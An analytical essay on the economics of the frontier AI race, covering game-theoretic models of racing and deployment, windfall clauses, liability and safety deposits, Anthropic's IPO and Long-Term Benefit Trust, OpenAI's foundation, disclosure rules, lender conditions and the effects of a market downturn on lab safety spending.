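In the earlier example, AGI costs 10 to deploy and has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 200. The expected loss is 40, so the runner-up's share must be 44%. If each player would lose 400, the share rises to 47%, and it never needs to exceed half. Nobody knows the real danger, so Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, reasoning that players lose a limited amount by deploying late but might lose everything by deploying early.

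In Gan's model, too, a smaller prize weakens the race and lowers the risk. If the contested prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter, racing labs cut capability research from 50% to 8% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a binding promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. The clause would be hard to write because it would need a test of who counts as a serious rival. Otherwise, a company could enter the race only to collect the loser's payment. Alphabet could also report its AI profits as search profits. The hardest problem is enforcement, because a winner with the decisive power Tan imagines could refuse to pay. The clause is more believable for an ordinary commercial lead, where courts could still enforce it, but in that case customers already leave the runner-up a large share.

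Shareholdings between rivals already let one developer gain a little if another wins the race. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion more of Anthropic's shares when Anthropic went public. That was less than 1% of the company, though Google already owned other shares. Such stakes would have to be far larger to slow Google down, and competition authorities might object long before then.

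### Publishing every discovery

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead of the others, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so a lab that sped up would bring the danger forward for everyone, including itself, and would have to weigh all of that danger. In the model, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%.

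The result depends on complete and immediate publication. If labs publish six months late, they keep a six-month head start, which preserves part of the reason to race. If they keep some research private, they will race on that research. Gan's model also doesn't account for Chinese labs and people who want to misuse the findings, who could read them too. Labs would get no advantage from the discoveries they paid for, so they might stop funding useful research. Gan treats the result as a benchmark rather than a plan.

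Tan's windfall clause could share the money while the discoveries stay secret. Gan's labs share the discoveries but don't redistribute the money. Tan's proposal depends on the winner being honest, and Gan's depends on the honesty of researchers. Governments couldn't easily check either, although a payment at least leaves records.

### Making the developer pay for harm

In Tan's model of preemption, a catastrophe does the same harm to both players whoever deploys first, so its size doesn't affect their decisions. Liability makes the size matter, because only the player that deploys has to pay. In the same example, a player with no liability deploys first if AGI is worth at least 12.5.

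| What the developer must pay if its system fails | AGI must be worth at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 |
| 400 | 112.5 |

Tan recommends liability of 400, twice what one player would lose in a catastrophe, because the catastrophe hits both players. Smaller amounts still help. If AGI is worth 40, a player would deploy it without liability, but not with any liability above 110.

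Tan accepts that no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and the worst catastrophes would leave no court to enforce payment. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit money before they deploy, and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. The deposit could be much smaller than the liability, because a developer that skipped the certificate would be certain to lose the deposit but would face liability only in the one case in five where its system fails. A deposit of 80 would therefore deter it as much as liability of 400. But a certified developer would lose nothing, so the scheme would depend on how reliably the certificate showed that a system was safe.

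Liability deters a lab less once the possible damage exceeds what the lab is worth, because bankruptcy limits what its owners can lose. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected damage of $100 billion a year. If the lab is worth $1.5 trillion, its owners' expected loss is only $15 billion a year. If it is worth $50 billion, their expected loss is $500 million. Liability would do least to restrain the weakest lab, which may also be the one most tempted to hurry.

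Compulsory insurance would normally encourage caution, since insurers charge careless customers more. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Liability is most useful for accidents that a lab and its insurers could afford, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. Those accidents may have the same causes as worse ones, so preventing them could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

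### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its social purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets the board pursue both. Directors therefore have a good legal defence if they delay a model for safety and shareholders lose money. But they also face little legal risk if they rush a model out, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. According to Axios, the form might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

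The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give the purpose more weight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members whose power over the board would grow until they chose a majority of it. Lichtenberg reports that four of the five places were filled in October 2026, by Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like good overseers of a company but not like an AI safety body.

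In early October, the trust also lacked the board majority it had the right to choose. It could fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The chief executive decides tied votes.

It is also unclear who can overrule the trust. Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as loops read it before the listing, other shareholders could not overrule the trust and needed its consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock. But Anthropic has not published the trust's own agreement. The trust's outside lawyers wrote in the 2023 Harvard article that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its members' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, objected that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

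The listing probably moved this power towards the founders. Outside investors are unlikely to reach a large majority without the founders' controlling share, although that depends on how the unpublished agreement counts votes. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would need only the employees' support to overrule the trust. If fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds their share, that share lapses after 90 days, and the trust would then be much harder to resist.

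This arrangement does more to protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders than to protect the public from the company's decisions. Public investors couldn't stop the founders from halting training for a year, but the founders could also drop a safety measure. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so giving away 80% of those would leave about $4 billion. The pledge reduces a founder's financial gain from winning the race, but not their control of the company or the power that would come with winning.

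According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. The prospectus says less about what Anthropic would give up for safety. Mowshowitz titles one section of his analysis "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but his main complaint is that the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the filing gives the company "wiggle room" on its mission and predicts that pressure for profit will test that mission. The prospectus tells investors that Anthropic might put safety first but does not commit the company to doing so.

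### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's foundation has stronger powers on paper than Anthropic's trust. Under the October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, and a safety committee of the foundation can stop a release. Anthropic has no equally clear public rule. But the foundation also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it gains financially when the company does, whereas the members of Anthropic's trust have no such stake.

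The agreement may not last. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said it "wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement because the structure was making it hard to list at a good price. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, and may need to please new investors more than Anthropic does.

Formal control by a board has already failed once, at OpenAI. In November 2023, the company's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute was not simply about safety, but it showed that a board can't easily use its powers against the employees and the company that supplies the computers. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty if it tried to block a release that the staff wanted, though it could be much stronger if the staff shared its worries.

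### Disclosure rules and lenders' conditions

Securities law requires companies to tell investors how they could lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) makes the same complaint, that nobody asked the rest of the public.

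A second prospectus could help voters and regulators, but investors' reaction to it probably wouldn't slow the race. Investors read the warning about existential risk and then bought $81 billion of shares. A shareholder who thinks AI might kill everyone is no safer after selling, because somebody else will own the shares and the danger will be the same.

Requiring labs to disclose how capable their unreleased models are would do more to weaken the race. If they had to report this quickly, rivals would find out sooner when a lab broke away from a safe pace, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Labs could report capabilities without publishing their methods, so this would reveal much less than the open publication Gan considers. But disclosure could also alarm a rival into sprinting, as in Tan's account of the end of a race.

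Lenders can attach conditions to their money, and they have more reason than shareholders to avoid a disaster because they don't share in the gains if the lab succeeds. A loan agreement could require an independent audit before the lab receives each installment. But many of the companies financing Anthropic also sell to it. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers finance to help Anthropic pay for it and, since November 20, has owned about $1 billion of Anthropic shares. A lender like that wants the lab to use more chips. Amazon's remaining $15 billion already depends on Anthropic meeting targets for computing capacity, which rewards expansion.

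Anthropic could also turn down a loan with safety conditions. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale alongside it, enough to cover nearly three years of computing at the third quarter's rate. A lender would have more leverage over OpenAI, which still spends about twice what it takes in. But if only one lab accepted the conditions, its rivals would remain unrestrained, as with any restraint by one lab, unless all the large lenders asked for the same thing.

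### If the market falls

A fall in AI share prices would weaken the race in some ways. Companies would order fewer chips, and each lab would have less reason to hurry because the expected prize would be smaller. Some labs might close or merge. In Gan's model, reducing the number of racing labs from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. But data centres already under construction would still open, perhaps at lower rents, so research might not slow for a year or two.

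Labs short of money could become more dangerous in the meantime. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year, with $14 billion going to computing contracts it can't leave, $4 billion to building and selling products, and $2 billion to safety. If its income and funding fall to $17 billion, it must cut $3 billion from products and safety. Cutting both by the same percentage would halve the safety budget. If the lab spared its products because they bring in money, it would still be $1 billion short after ending all its safety work.

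Debt makes this worse. Suppose the lab owes 15. If it tests its next model carefully, it will earn 10, all of which goes to its lenders. If it hurries, it has a 30% chance of earning 30 and otherwise earns nothing. Hurrying earns less on average, 9 instead of 10, but it gives the owners a 30% chance of keeping 15, while careful testing leaves them with nothing. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Liability wouldn't discourage the owners, because they have nothing left to lose.

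The outcome would therefore depend on which labs ran short of money. Anthropic has enough cash to slow down without cutting safety. Google DeepMind and Meta can draw on advertising profits, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg can ignore a falling share price. OpenAI and smaller labs have less protection. A gradual fall that mainly stopped new data centres could give safety research time to catch up. A sudden fall that cut off new funding within weeks would be more likely to make the weaker labs cut safety first, while the richest kept going.

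Governments could prepare for that before prices fall. A legal minimum for safety spending would be hardest to evade if inspectors could see how a lab used its chips. Regulators could also require frontier labs to plan for their own failure, as large banks already must. Each lab would have to name who would take over its models and set aside money to keep paying the people who guard them.
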